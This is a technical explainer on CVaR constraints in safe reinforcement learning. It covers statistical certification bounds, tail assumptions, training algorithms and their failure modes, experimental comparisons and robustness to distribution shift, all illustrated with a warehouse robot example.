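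The rest is unavoidable. Suppose a robot also has a 0.03% chance per episode of starting a fire, with a cost of 10,000. Its CVaR is about 78, but a sample of 10,000 episodes has about a 5% chance of containing no fire. A valid 95% bound therefore can't routinely fall much below 78 on samples without a fire.

In the previous section, assigning a cost of 1,000,000 to a catastrophe made the constraint limit its probability to one in a million, but a cost that high also means that verifying the constraint takes a very large number of episodes. Suppose a robot's episodes all cost either nothing or 1,000,000, and every recorded episode cost nothing. To certify that the CVaR is at most 20, the 2019 bound needs about 1.5 trillion episodes and Mhammedi and colleagues' bound needs about 38 million, whereas a direct count of failure-free episodes needs about 3 million.

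### Why some assumption about the tail is necessary

If the developer knows neither a maximum cost nor anything else about the tail, no finite upper bound on CVaR computed from the sample can be valid for every distribution. Suppose the warehouse robot also has a one in ten million chance per episode of an event with cost M. A sample of 10,000 episodes misses the event 99.9% of the time, and the bound is then the same as for the original robot. But the event adds about M/500,000 to CVaR, so if M is large enough, the true CVaR exceeds the bound in almost every sample.

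VaR doesn't have this problem, because such a rare event hardly changes it. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives a confidence interval for VaR that needs no assumption about the tail. In the sample of 10,000 episodes, 1% had a cost above 20, and the confidence band adds 1.2 percentage points. The true probability of exceeding 20 is therefore at most 2.2% with 95% confidence, whatever the maximum cost. So this sample is enough to certify a VaR constraint with a budget of 20 at α = 0.05, but not the CVaR constraint, even if no episode can have a cost above 50. This is a practical argument for VaR constraints, although they don't account for how far an episode exceeds the budget.

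### Light and heavy tails

If the cost has no known maximum, we can instead make an assumption about the shape of its tail. The mildest case is a light tail, where the probability of exceeding a given cost falls at least exponentially as that cost rises. Kolla and colleagues gave early CVaR bounds for unbounded costs with light tails. These bounds limit the chance that the estimate is too high, but a safety claim needs a limit on the chance that it is too low.

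Another problem is that their theorem for sub-Gaussian costs, whose tails fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution, assumes a condition that no such distribution satisfies. The theorem requires the spread parameter σ to be less than the distance from the mean to VaR divided by √(2 ln(1/α)), but the definition of sub-Gaussian implies that σ is at least that large. For a normal distribution at α = 0.05, VaR is 1.645σ above the mean, so the condition becomes σ < 0.67σ.

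*Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) bounds both overestimates and underestimates of CVaR. For light-tailed costs, the error at a given confidence level shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√n). The constant of proportionality depends on the cost distribution, including its density near VaR, which the developer doesn't know. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution without gaps, but the warehouse robot's costs take only three values. The result therefore describes how quickly estimates improve without giving the developer a numerical error bound for a safety claim.

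For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues assume only that the mean of |Z|^p is below a known limit for some p between 1 and 2. They also change the estimator to ignore any cost above a cutoff that rises with each episode, which helps keep one enormous cost from dominating the estimate. The number of episodes needed for an error of size η grows as (1/(αη))^(p/(p−1)). Halving the error takes 4 times as many episodes at p = 2, 8 times at p = 1.5 and 64 times at p = 1.2.

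This cutoff can exclude the severe failures that a safety test needs to count. For the warehouse robot, the mean of Z² is 29, so a developer might use p = 2 and u = 30. At 95% confidence, the estimator leaves out every rack toppled in the first 249 episodes. If u is correct, the effect fades as the sample grows. If the developer underestimated the tail and set u too low, the estimator discards the episodes that would have shown that u was too low.

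A better algorithm can't remove the slow convergence. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that the exponent is the best possible under this kind of assumption. They also show that if the dependence between observations fades quickly enough, n observations are about as informative as n/log n independent ones, up to a constant. This result could apply to a real warehouse, where a badly stacked rack affects several runs in a row.

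### Extrapolating from milder episodes

Extreme value theory estimates the far tail from less extreme observations. Say the developer wants CVaR at α = 0.001 and has 10,000 episodes, so only ten costs enter the sample estimate. The peaks-over-threshold method instead picks a lower threshold u, perhaps one that 500 episodes exceed, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. This is the family that Keswani and colleagues assumed, with tail shape ν and a scale σ for the size of the excesses. With s = P(Z > u)/α, the estimate is:

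CVaR_α(Z) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ν) · (1 + (s^ν − 1)/ν)

All 500 excesses now contribute, which makes the estimate steadier, but it still depends heavily on ν. Here s = 0.05/0.001 = 50. If σ = 10, CVaR exceeds the threshold by about 49 for an exponential tail (ν = 0), 87 for ν = 0.2 and 263 for ν = 0.5. CVaR is infinite if ν is 1 or more.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, analyse two biases in the peaks-over-threshold estimate. The first arises because the true tail above the threshold u is only approximately generalised Pareto, and the second because the parameters are fitted to that tail. Raising u reduces both biases but leaves less data. Troop and colleagues estimate the biases and subtract them, which allows a lower threshold. In their simulations, the corrected estimator was more accurate than the estimators they compared it with.

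Troop and colleagues' confidence interval has the right coverage only in the limit of many samples, so that coverage isn't guaranteed with 10,000 episodes. The theory also assumes a continuous heavy-tailed distribution with ν below 1, whose tail settles into a regular shape. They point out that this includes all the common heavy-tailed distributions, and that exceptions are fairly contrived. This is more reassuring for market losses or flood damage than for a robot, whose worst failures may have different causes from its minor ones. A curve fitted to the frequency and size of a robot's scrapes may therefore be a poor guide to the fires it causes.

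The method seems useful for training. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) applies it to policies with few parameters and reports that methods based on the plain sample estimate can control extreme risk quite poorly when tail data are scarce. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extends it to neural networks and tests it on hedging financial options. Policies trained with extrapolation hedged about as well in normal markets as those trained with the plain estimate, and had lower losses in extreme scenarios at every training sample size considered. This is evidence that extrapolation gives a better training signal in a field where its assumptions are plausible, but not that it gives an upper bound on a particular policy's CVaR.

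### Sampling from a simpler model

Detailed simulation can be slow, so a developer may prefer to run most episodes in a faster, cruder simulator. Pariente and Indelman's 2025 paper shows what such episodes imply about the detailed one. Let Y be the cost in the fast simulator, and suppose that the two distribution functions never differ by more than ε. Then:

CVaR_α(Z) ≤ (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · CVaR_(α−ε)(Y), if ε < α

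where b is the maximum cost in either simulator. The 2019 bound is the special case in which Y is the recorded sample and ε is the width of the confidence band.

Even a small difference between simulators can raise the bound substantially. If Y has exactly the example's distribution and ε is 0.01, the bound at α = 0.05 is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 for a maximum cost of 50. With a maximum of 10,000, it is 2,016. Running more episodes in the fast simulator wouldn't lower these bounds, because the calculation already uses Y's exact distribution.

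*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies these bounds to agents that only partly observe their surroundings and plan while acting. The agent simulates possible futures in a simplified model and discards actions that the bounds show to be worse than others. In the experiments, this saved substantial computing time, and the bounds reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones. The size of the discrepancy is estimated from sampled trajectories, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

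The cost in that work is also an average over what the agent believes about its surroundings. If an agent takes one action per episode and always believes that the action has a 1% chance of costing 50, the recorded cost is 0.5 in every episode, so its CVaR is also 0.5. If the belief is accurate, the CVaR of the actual cost at α = 0.05 is 10.

### Reusing the episodes that chose the policy

The bounds for a fixed policy don't hold if the same episodes were also used to choose that policy. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of the worse robot, all with a true CVaR of 26, for 100 episodes each and keep the one with the lowest estimate. There is a 94% chance that at least one version topples no racks in its test. In that case, the chosen version's estimate is at most 10, even though its true CVaR is still 26.

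Training involves many choices based on estimated costs. An algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction lowered the estimated cost, and a developer may save the version with the best recent results. Heavy-tailed costs make these choices even less reliable. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one of two options has the lower true CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse which one looks better in the sample. The probability of drawing such a sample falls slowly with the sample size n, roughly as n^(1−p), where p is the order of the highest finite moment and lies between 1 and 2.

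If the candidates were fixed before the test, the developer can correct for choosing among them by dividing the permitted error probability δ by the number of candidates, so that all the bounds hold at once. With 10,000 episodes per candidate and a maximum cost of 50, the bound for a chosen policy with the example's proportions rises from 27.8 with one candidate to 31.8 with 20 and 35.8 with 1,000. Mansouri proves that the error for M candidates grows only as √(log(2M)/(αn)), and that this is the best possible rate. But the candidates in training aren't fixed in advance, because each new policy depends on earlier results.

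Mhammedi and colleagues' bound allows for this. The developer chooses a probability distribution over policies before seeing any data, and training then produces a second distribution, concentrated on policies that did well. The more the second differs from the first, the larger the correction. For costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

average CVaR ≤ Ĉ + √(27ĈK/(5αn)) + 2εₙĈ + 27K/(5αn)

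Here K is the sum of ln(N/δ) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much they differ. N is log₂(n/α) rounded up. Ĉ is the sample CVaR of the episode costs, with each episode's cost first averaged over the trained policies, and εₙ is a smaller sampling error that does not depend on the divergence.

For the 10,000 episodes with a maximum cost of 50, the bound is 32.6 at a divergence of 0 and 42.7 at 10. At 20 it is more than 50, which is useless because the cost can't exceed 50 anyway. A trained neural network with thousands of parameters can easily have a divergence far above 20, so the developer would need many more episodes or a starting distribution that already puts more probability on good policies.

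The theorem also assumes that the same n random situations can be replayed under any policy. This is possible in a simulator with fixed random seeds, but not in a real warehouse. The result also limits only the average of the CVaRs of many policies, so a few of them can be much worse. Zhang and Weng's average over starting states has the same weakness.

Testing the policy on fresh episodes is usually the better solution. After training, the developer fixes the policy and runs new episodes. Because these episodes did not influence any earlier decision, the bounds for a single policy apply without any correction for how the policy was selected during training.

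That protection holds for only one test, because if a policy fails and the developer retrains it and tests again, the earlier results influence the choice of policy. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe policies passes is 40%, assuming the tests are independent. A developer who expects up to ten attempts can keep that chance to at most 5% by running each test at 99.5% confidence, which raises the bound in the example from 27.8 to about 31.0.

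## Do trained policies meet their own constraint in the training environment?

Trained policies often violate their CVaR constraint even in the training environment. An algorithm that enforces the constraint stops increasing the penalty on cost once its estimate of the CVaR is within the limit, but the policy's true CVaR can still be above that limit.

### The training loop

Most deep algorithms for this problem repeat four steps:

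1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the CVaR of cost from these records.
3. Raise a penalty weight λ if the estimate is above the budget, and lower it if the estimate is below.
4. Adjust the policy slightly to increase expected reward minus λ times the estimated CVaR.

The usual rule for the third step is λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the estimate and η a small step size. With η = 0.01 and a budget of 20, an estimate of 26 raises λ by 0.06. The weight λ stops changing when the estimate equals the budget. If more reward requires more risk, training therefore tends to settle with the estimate at the budget, and any error in the estimate shifts the policy's true CVaR away from it. If the estimate is 6 too low, the true CVaR settles at about 26.

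*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) points out that many constraint violations early in training can also raise the penalty weight so much that the policy becomes far too cautious. In the paper's simulation of a wheeled robot, two CVaR algorithms with penalty weights produced agents that never left their starting positions.

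Kim and Oh use a trust region instead. Each update solves a small constrained problem and limits how far the policy may move, so that predictions made from old data stay roughly valid. They prove an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR, assuming that total cost is normally distributed. In the practical algorithm, they drop the bound's error term because that term would hinder large updates, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

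### A Gaussian fitted to cost

The second step, estimating the tail, is where the algorithms differ most. Yang and colleagues train one critic to predict the mean μ of future cost from a given state and action, and another to predict its variance σ². They then treat future cost as Gaussian, which gives CVaR in closed form:

CVaR_α = μ + k_α σ, with k_α = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and k_α is about 2.06 at α = 0.05. This takes little computation because the critics can learn from single steps. The predicted cost from one state is the immediate cost plus the discounted prediction at the next state, and a similar formula holds for the variance.

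But episode costs are rarely Gaussian. The worse of the two warehouse robots, for example, topples a rack (cost 50) in 2% of episodes and scrapes one (cost 10) in 4%. Its mean cost is 1.4 and its standard deviation is about 7.2, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 1.4 + 2.06 × 7.2, or about 16.3. The true CVaR is 26. An algorithm using this formula would accept the robot under a budget of 20, even if its estimates of the mean and variance were exact.

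The Gaussian formula can underestimate CVaR by more when α is smaller. For a given mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest possible CVaR is μ + σ√((1 − α)/α), which is the quantity Tangri and Calliess constrain. At α = 0.05, this maximum is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the Gaussian formula gives 2.06. At α = 0.001, the maximum is 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the Gaussian formula gives 3.4.

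For extremely rare costs, the formula instead overestimates CVaR. The robot that starts a fire costing 10,000 in 0.03% of episodes has a CVaR of about 78, but the Gaussian formula gives about 361 because the fires add so much variance. The formula errs on the safe side here only if the variance critic was trained on data that includes fires. Without them, it would give about 12.

Gaussian estimates of failure probability can be much further off. In two of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, the cost limit was typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the policy's mean cost. If costs were Gaussian, the probability of exceeding the limit would be around one in a billion and one in ten million, respectively. The measured rates were about 2 million and 30,000 times higher.

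Kim and Oh's choice of α also relies on the Gaussian assumption. They recommend setting α so that the agent commits fewer than 25 violations in 1,000 steps with 95% probability. This gives α ≈ 0.125, the value in their experiments, because k_α is then about 1.65, the number of standard deviations from the mean to the 95th percentile of a Gaussian. Without the assumption, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the probability of exceeding the limit is at most 1/(1 + 1.65²), or 27%, rather than 5%.

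Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a generalised Pareto distribution matched the tail of the costs recorded during training better than a Gaussian did. They add that the Pareto distribution can fit poorly when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones.

### Learned quantiles and sampled episodes

A critic can also learn the distribution of future cost without assuming its shape. Keswani and colleagues train a network that takes a state, an action and a number between 0 and 1, and returns the corresponding quantile of future cost. Averaging the quantiles in the top fraction α gives CVaR.

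The error in the critic's CVaR estimate is provably at most δ/√α, where δ is the critic's root-mean-square error over all quantiles. At α = 0.05, that is about 4.5δ. The error reaches this bound when the critic is off by a constant amount in the tail and correct everywhere else, so a critic can look accurate overall and still estimate CVaR poorly. Computing δ requires the true cost distribution, so the bound can't certify that a policy meets its constraint.

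Ying and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-PPO, estimates CVaR without a cost critic. It runs a batch of complete episodes, computes the total reward of each one and puts these totals into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. It updates the threshold w by gradient steps, along with the policy and the penalty weight. The estimate comes from real outcomes, but it has the sampling error of any tail average, and Kim and Oh attribute the algorithm's poor results in their tests to this variance. CVaR-PPO also recalculates its limit from recent returns during training, so a policy that meets this limit may not meet one chosen in advance.

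Sampling is harder during training than when testing a finished policy. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan et al., 2026) explains that every update changes the distribution of costs, and that correlations between trajectories reduce the independent information they provide. Pooling episodes over a longer period gives more data, but some of it comes from earlier versions of the policy.

Keswani and colleagues combine two of these approaches. They adjust the penalty weight using the sample CVaR of recent episodes, because a critic that underestimates the tail early in training would keep the weight too low. This corrects how strongly the algorithm penalises cost, but the critic still determines which actions count as costly, so it can misdirect the policy even when the weight is right.

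### Why critics are weakest in the tail

A critic is trained to reduce its average error over recorded steps. If a robot enters a narrow aisle in one step out of 10,000, the aisle contributes about one ten-thousandth of the training signal. The critic's prediction there comes mostly from what it learned about other places, and what it learned in wide aisles may not apply to narrow ones. Critics also learn from their own predictions at the next state, so an error about the narrow aisle spreads to the states that lead into it.

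Policy updates make this worse by favouring actions with low predicted cost, some of which only look safe because the critic underestimates their cost. If the policy chooses these actions, it collects data that can correct the critic, but only after incurring the cost, and a rare accident may not occur before training ends.

Yang and colleagues guard against the same problem in their reward critics with a standard method. They train two and use the lower prediction, which reduces overestimates. They don't do this for cost, where the cautious choice would be the higher prediction. Keswani and colleagues train several reward critics but only one cost critic. When they trained the cost critic with the same noisy method as the reward critics, its CVaR estimates became inaccurate.

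Off-policy algorithms add another error by reusing steps from earlier policies, which they store in a replay buffer. This saves simulation time, but the current policy may no longer visit the states in those steps. Kim and Oh tested a version of their method that treated stored data as if it came from the current policy. It violated the constraint more often than the version that corrected for the difference.

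### Why the best policy has to track its cost so far

When a constraint limits mean cost, the cost already incurred doesn't affect which action is best, since it is the same whatever the robot does next. Under a CVaR constraint, the best action can depend on the cost already incurred, because the formula counts only cost above the threshold w. A robot well below the threshold can incur some cost without affecting the tail, but once it reaches the threshold, all further cost counts.

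Suppose the robot has a 5% chance of scraping two racks in the first half of an episode, for a cost of 20, and otherwise incurs no cost in that half. It then reaches a junction where a shortcut brings extra reward but always adds 15 to the cost. If it takes the shortcut only when its cost so far is zero, 95% of episodes have a total cost of 15 and 5% have a total cost of 20. CVaR at α = 0.05 is then 20, which satisfies a budget of 20.

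A policy that observes only the junction can't distinguish these cases. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, CVaR rises to 20 + 15q, so it can meet the constraint only by never taking the shortcut, and it loses the extra reward in 95% of episodes.

The constraint used by Yang and colleagues can fail in the opposite way. It limits future cost from each state, and at the junction the shortcut's future cost is 15, which is within the budget whatever happened before. If the robot always takes the shortcut, CVaR over whole episodes is 35. An accurate prediction from the start of the episode would reveal this, but the algorithm adjusts its penalty weight using an average over stored states, in which later states can outweigh the starting state.

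The standard solution, by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011, is to add a running total to the state. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out that the learning signal then arrives only at the end of an episode, and that the usual iterative calculation can converge to a value of zero everywhere, which gives no basis for choosing between actions. They instead penalise each step by the amount it adds to the excess over the threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 20, the shortcut's penalty is 0 for a robot with no cost so far and 15 for one that has scraped two racks. This change leaves the best policy the same, and the calculation converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess. Their algorithms maximise the CVaR of total reward rather than enforcing a budget, and they round the running total to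 a grid, so deep constrained algorithms can't use them unchanged.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed another method in 2015, which splits the CVaR of an episode into CVaRs at later states, each with its own adjusted tail level. Muni and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hau and colleagues that this decomposition optimises the wrong objective and doesn't find the best policy. They also note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only over policies that depend on the current state. Such policies can still meet a CVaR constraint, but may have to give up reward to do so, as at the junction.

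### What the experiments measured

Published results are hard to compare because they rarely measure the quantity that the algorithm constrains:

| Work | Constrained quantity | Main safety result | When measured | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Oh | CVaR, from a Gaussian fit | Number of unsafe steps | During training | 5 |
| Gao and colleagues | A high quantile of cost | Mean cost | During training | 6 |
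| Keswani and colleagues | CVaR, from learned quantiles | Mean cost | After training, over 30 episodes | 5 |
| Chemingui and colleagues | A risk score for costs near or above the limit | Share of episodes within the limit | Last 20% of training | 6 |
| Tangri and Calliess | VaR, through mean and variance | Share of episodes over the limit | Second half of training | 30 |

None of these main results is a CVaR, but a violation frequency above α proves that a policy broke its CVaR constraint.

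Tangri and Calliess's comparison allows this test. They set α = 0.02 and trained their own method, called Canary, alongside two algorithms that constrain CVaR. One is CVaR-PPO, here applied to cost, and the other is CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method with a critic that predicts the distribution of cost. The table shows the average share of episodes over the limit and, in brackets, how many of the 30 runs kept their own average at or below 2%:

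| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CVaR-PPO | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with limited battery | 0.2% (30) | 3.8% (0) | 4.8% (1) | 69.4% (0) |
| Navigation around hazards | 1.1% (26) | 1.5% (26) | 4.5% (14) | 51.2% (0) |
| Frozen-lake grid | 1.6% (26) | 2.0% (16) | 35.4% (0) | 30.8% (0) |

On the walking task, each of the 30 CVaR-CPO runs exceeded the cost limit more than 2% of the time, averaged over the second half of training, so every run must have had policies that broke the CVaR constraint in that period. On the frozen lake, CVaR-PPO exceeded the limit more often than an algorithm with no constraint. On navigation, CVaR-CPO exceeded it only 1.5% of the time, but this doesn't show that the constraint held, because the costs above the limit could be large. These figures are averages over policies that were still changing, and the developers of a competing method ran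 the comparison.

Canary also missed its own constraint. In every run of the walking and navigation tasks, the mean and variance of cost ended outside the region that the Cantelli constraint allows. The share of episodes over the limit was still below 2% in most runs, because the constraint is much stricter than that target requires. This strictness lowered reward, which averaged 81 for Canary and 123 for CVaR-CPO on the walking task.

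Chemingui and colleagues' results are more favourable. Their method increases reward only while recent costs resemble a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable, and otherwise only reduces cost. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 25, 98.7% of its episodes were within the limit, compared with 25.8% for Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits mean cost. Sauté and Simmer, which add the remaining budget to the state, reached 56% and 86%, so tracking cost isn't enough by itself to keep nearly all episodes within the limit.

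Keeping 98.7% of episodes within the cost limit of 25 would satisfy a VaR constraint at α = 0.05, but CVaR could still vary widely. If the other 1.3% of episodes barely exceeded 25, CVaR would be at most about 25. If each of them had the maximum cost of 1,000, CVaR could be almost 280. SteinGate's safety check wouldn't distinguish these two cases, because it treats all costs above the limit as equal.

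The same experiments include Gao and colleagues' method, which kept 98.8% of episodes within the limit on that task, but the average reward in those episodes was only 3.7, against 9.8 for SteinGate. Gao and colleagues describe their method as achieving zero constraint violations, but their theorem guarantees only that expected cost stays within the limit, and their training curves also show mean cost. Yang and colleagues' algorithm had a mean cost above the limit of 25 on two of the eight tasks, so its CVaR must also have exceeded 25 on those tasks, since CVaR is never below the mean.

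Kim and Oh count a step as unsafe if the robot came too close to an obstacle. With their standard settings on a navigation task, about 0.07% of steps were unsafe, but the total over training was still about 45,000. Doubling the amount of data used for each policy update reduced the total to about 28,000. The total matters most when training on a physical robot, because the unsafe steps then happen in the real world.

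Keswani and colleagues tested trained policies on ten tasks with a cost limit of 25, and their method's mean cost was below the limit on all ten. On a hopping task, however, the mean was 12.5 with a reported spread of 23.4. That spread is too large for costs that all lie between 0 and 25, so some of the averaged results must have exceeded the limit.

In the driving task, which had a stricter limit of 0.1, every algorithm the researchers tested settled at a mean cost above the limit. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the simulated traffic. Their own method had the lowest mean cost, but its CVaR was also above the limit.

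## Which changes in conditions does the constraint already cover?

Even if a policy's true CVaR in training is within the budget, the policy will run in a warehouse that differs from the simulator. The constraint covers some of these differences without extra training. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes risk-sensitive methods, which account for how likely each outcome is, from robust methods, which guard against the worst case in a set of plausible environments. A CVaR constraint is both risk-sensitive and robust, because CVaR is also the highest mean cost that a particular set of changed conditions can produce.

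### CVaR as a worst-case mean

The set contains every distribution of episodes Q whose density ratio to P is at most 1/α. At α = 0.05, Q can make any training episode up to 20 times as frequent, make it rarer or leave it out. Then:

CVaR_α(Z) = the maximum of E_Q[Z] over all Q with a density ratio of at most 1/α

This is the dual form of CVaR, which Pariente and Indelman trace to a 1999 paper by Artzner and colleagues. The proof first shows that no Q in the set has a mean cost above CVaR. For any threshold w, the mean cost under Q is at most w plus the mean excess over w under Q. Q makes each episode at most 1/α times as likely as P does, so E_Q[Z] ≤ w + E[(Z − w)⁺]/α. The minimum of the right-hand side over w is CVaR, so E_Q[Z] is at most CVaR. The proof then shows that one Q reaches this limit. That Q multiplies the probability of the worst fraction α of episodes by 1/α and gives the rest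 zero probability, so its mean cost is the mean of that worst fraction.

In the example with 1,000 episodes, if scraped and toppled racks both become 20 times as frequent, the robot scrapes a rack (cost 10) in 80% of episodes and topples one (cost 50) in the other 20%. The mean cost is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18, which equals the CVaR in training. The robot damages something in every episode, but its mean cost is within the budget of 20.

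The strongest argument that the constraint protects against distribution shift is that the developer doesn't have to predict which episodes will become more frequent. They only have to predict that none will become more than 20 times as frequent.

### What a limited density ratio guarantees

The dual form limits the mean cost in deployment, but the developer promised a limit on the tail. Suppose the density ratio is at most κ and the policy satisfies CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d in training. Then three limits hold in deployment:

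- The mean cost is at most d, if κ ≤ 1/α.
- The probability of a cost above d is at most κα.
- CVaR at level κα is at most d, if κα ≤ 1.

The first claim is the dual form of CVaR. The second holds because the constraint keeps the probability of exceeding d in training at or below α, and deployment multiplies that probability by at most κ. For the third, any distribution whose density ratio to the deployment distribution Q is at most 1/(κα) has a density ratio to the training distribution P of at most κ × 1/(κα) = 1/α, so its mean cost is at most d. By the dual form, the highest such mean is the deployment CVaR at level κα, so that CVaR is also at most d.

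With κ = 4 and α = 0.05, the mean cost is at most 20, at most 20% of episodes cost more than 20, and the worst 20% of episodes cost at most 20 on average. The average cost of the worst 5% can still exceed 20. For example, if scraped and toppled racks both become four times as frequent, the robot topples a rack in 4% of episodes, and CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 18 to 42.

The table compares the guaranteed limits with the worst that could happen to the example robot:

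| Maximum density ratio | Limit on mean cost | Limit on share of episodes over 20 | Robot's worst mean cost | Robot's worst share over 20 | Robot's worst CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.9 | 1% | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 3.6 | 4% | 42 |
| 20 | 20 | none | 18 | 20% | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | none | 26 | 40% | 50 |

The last row uses an extra result for nonnegative costs. When κ is above 1/α, the mean cost is at most καd, so the guarantee on the mean weakens gradually as κ grows.

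A developer who wants the original bound to hold in deployment can train with a smaller tail level. To keep CVaR at α = 0.05 within 20 for ratios up to 4, the training constraint has to apply at α = 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The example robot would fail this constraint, since its CVaR at that level is 42. The developer also needs four times as many episodes to have the same number in the tail.

The limit on the probability of a catastrophe with cost K above d rises in proportion to κ, from αd/K to καd/K. With K = 1,000,000 and the usual budget, a κ of 4 raises the limit from one in a million to four in a million. So if the developer has assigned a catastrophe a high enough cost, its probability can stay low even after a large shift.

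### Places that make up part of training

The ratio is easy to calculate when deployment is one part of training. Suppose 10% of simulated episodes take place in cold stores, and a customer uses the robot only in cold stores. Each of those episodes is then ten times as frequent as in training, so the mean cost is at most 20 if the simulated cold stores are accurate. At α = 0.05, the same holds for any kind of place that accounts for at least 5% of training episodes.

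The cramped loading bay, where the robot always topples a rack, accounted for 1% of training episodes. If the robot works only there after deployment, the density ratio is 100, which is too high for the guarantee to apply, and the mean cost is 50.

Statisticians use the same idea to make predictions that work across environments. In *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026), an environment that supplies a share p of the data can receive a weight of at most p/α. The method applies this cap only to the part of the prediction error explained by differences between environments. If an environment also has more noise than average, its total error can still be unlimited by the method even when its shift is covered. A constraint on an episode's total cost doesn't have this gap, since it counts cost from every source.

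### An adversary with a budget

In the 2015 paper with Tamar, Chow and colleagues apply the dual form to the individual steps of an episode. They imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of each transition from one state to the next by a factor δ, as long as the probabilities from each state still add up to 1. The product of these factors along any episode must not exceed 1/α:

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

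By their Proposition 1, the highest mean cost the adversary can cause equals CVaR_α. An episode's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so when the adversary multiplies each of these by a factor, the episode's probability is multiplied by the product of the factors. This product is the density ratio, so the result follows from the dual form of CVaR.

At α = 0.05, the adversary could make one event 20 times as likely at a single step. Or it could double the probability of an event at each of four steps, for a combined factor of 16, and raise another by 25% at a fifth. It can't apply a factor of 20 at every step. Chow and colleagues contrast this with a common type of robust method they consider very conservative, in which the worst can happen at every step.

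The equality holds exactly only if the factors can depend on the whole episode so far, but as written they depend only on the current and next states. Suppose the robot passes two corners and scrapes a rack at each with probability 0.5, and its state between the corners doesn't record the first scrape. At α = 0.75, CVaR is 13.3, but an adversary without memory can raise the mean cost only to 11.7. CVaR is still an upper limit on the mean cost such an adversary can cause, so the safety argument isn't weakened.

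Proposition 1 also holds even though Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) refuted the same paper's algorithm in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The algorithm picks the best action separately for each way the adversary could divide its budget among later states, but a real policy has to act without knowing the division. This error doesn't affect Proposition 1, which concerns a fixed policy. However, Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that this kind of algorithm can calculate a more favourable value for a policy than its true CVaR, so a developer who uses such an algorithm should measure CVaR from complete episodes.

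### How small changes compound

Small changes at every step can quickly use up the adversary's budget, which here is a maximum density ratio of 20. If an event is 5% more likely at each step in the real warehouse, an episode in which it happens every time has a density ratio of 1.05^61 = 19.6 after 61 steps and 20.6 after 62. Over 1,000 steps, the budget allows an increase of only 0.3% per step. A smaller α doesn't help much. At α = 0.001 the budget is 50 times larger, but 5% increases use it up after 141 steps instead of 61.

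However, these figures describe the most extreme episode, and most episodes have much smaller ratios. Say the robot's wheels slip independently at each step, with probability 10% in the simulator and 10.5% in the real warehouse. If the wheels slip at all 1,000 steps of an episode, its ratio is above 10²¹. In a normal episode they slip only about a hundred times. Each step without a slip lowers the ratio, because it is slightly less likely in the real warehouse than in the simulator. The ratio is below 4 in about 99% of real episodes, and it exceeds 20 in fewer than one in a million.

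The guarantees can allow for such exceptions. If the ratio exceeds κ in a fraction ε of deployment episodes, the probability of a cost above d is at most κα + ε, because at worst every exception costs more than d. For κ = 4, this limit is about 21%, compared with 20% without exceptions. Similarly, if costs lie between 0 and b and κ is at most 1/α, the mean cost is at most d + εb. With κ = 20 and a maximum cost of 1,000, the slippery floor raises the limit on the mean from 20 to at most 20.001. So the constraint covers this shift despite its high maximum ratio.

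The constraint doesn't cover a much larger change. If slips rise from 10% to 15%, the density ratio of a typical 1,000-step episode is about 200,000, which makes the guarantee useless. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the ratios at each step are independent, the mean square of the episode's ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. Over training episodes, this mean square is 1.3 for the small change in slipping and about 800 billion for the larger one.

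### Why the ratio is seldom known

To calculate the density ratio, the developer would need the probabilities of events in the real warehouse, and with those, they could just put the probabilities in the simulator. They could instead estimate the ratio from data. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains classifiers to tell transitions in one environment from transitions in another and converts their outputs into density ratios, which requires data from both environments. To find out whether racks topple in 1% or 4% of real episodes, the developer would need a few hundred real episodes, in which the robot would probably topple several racks.

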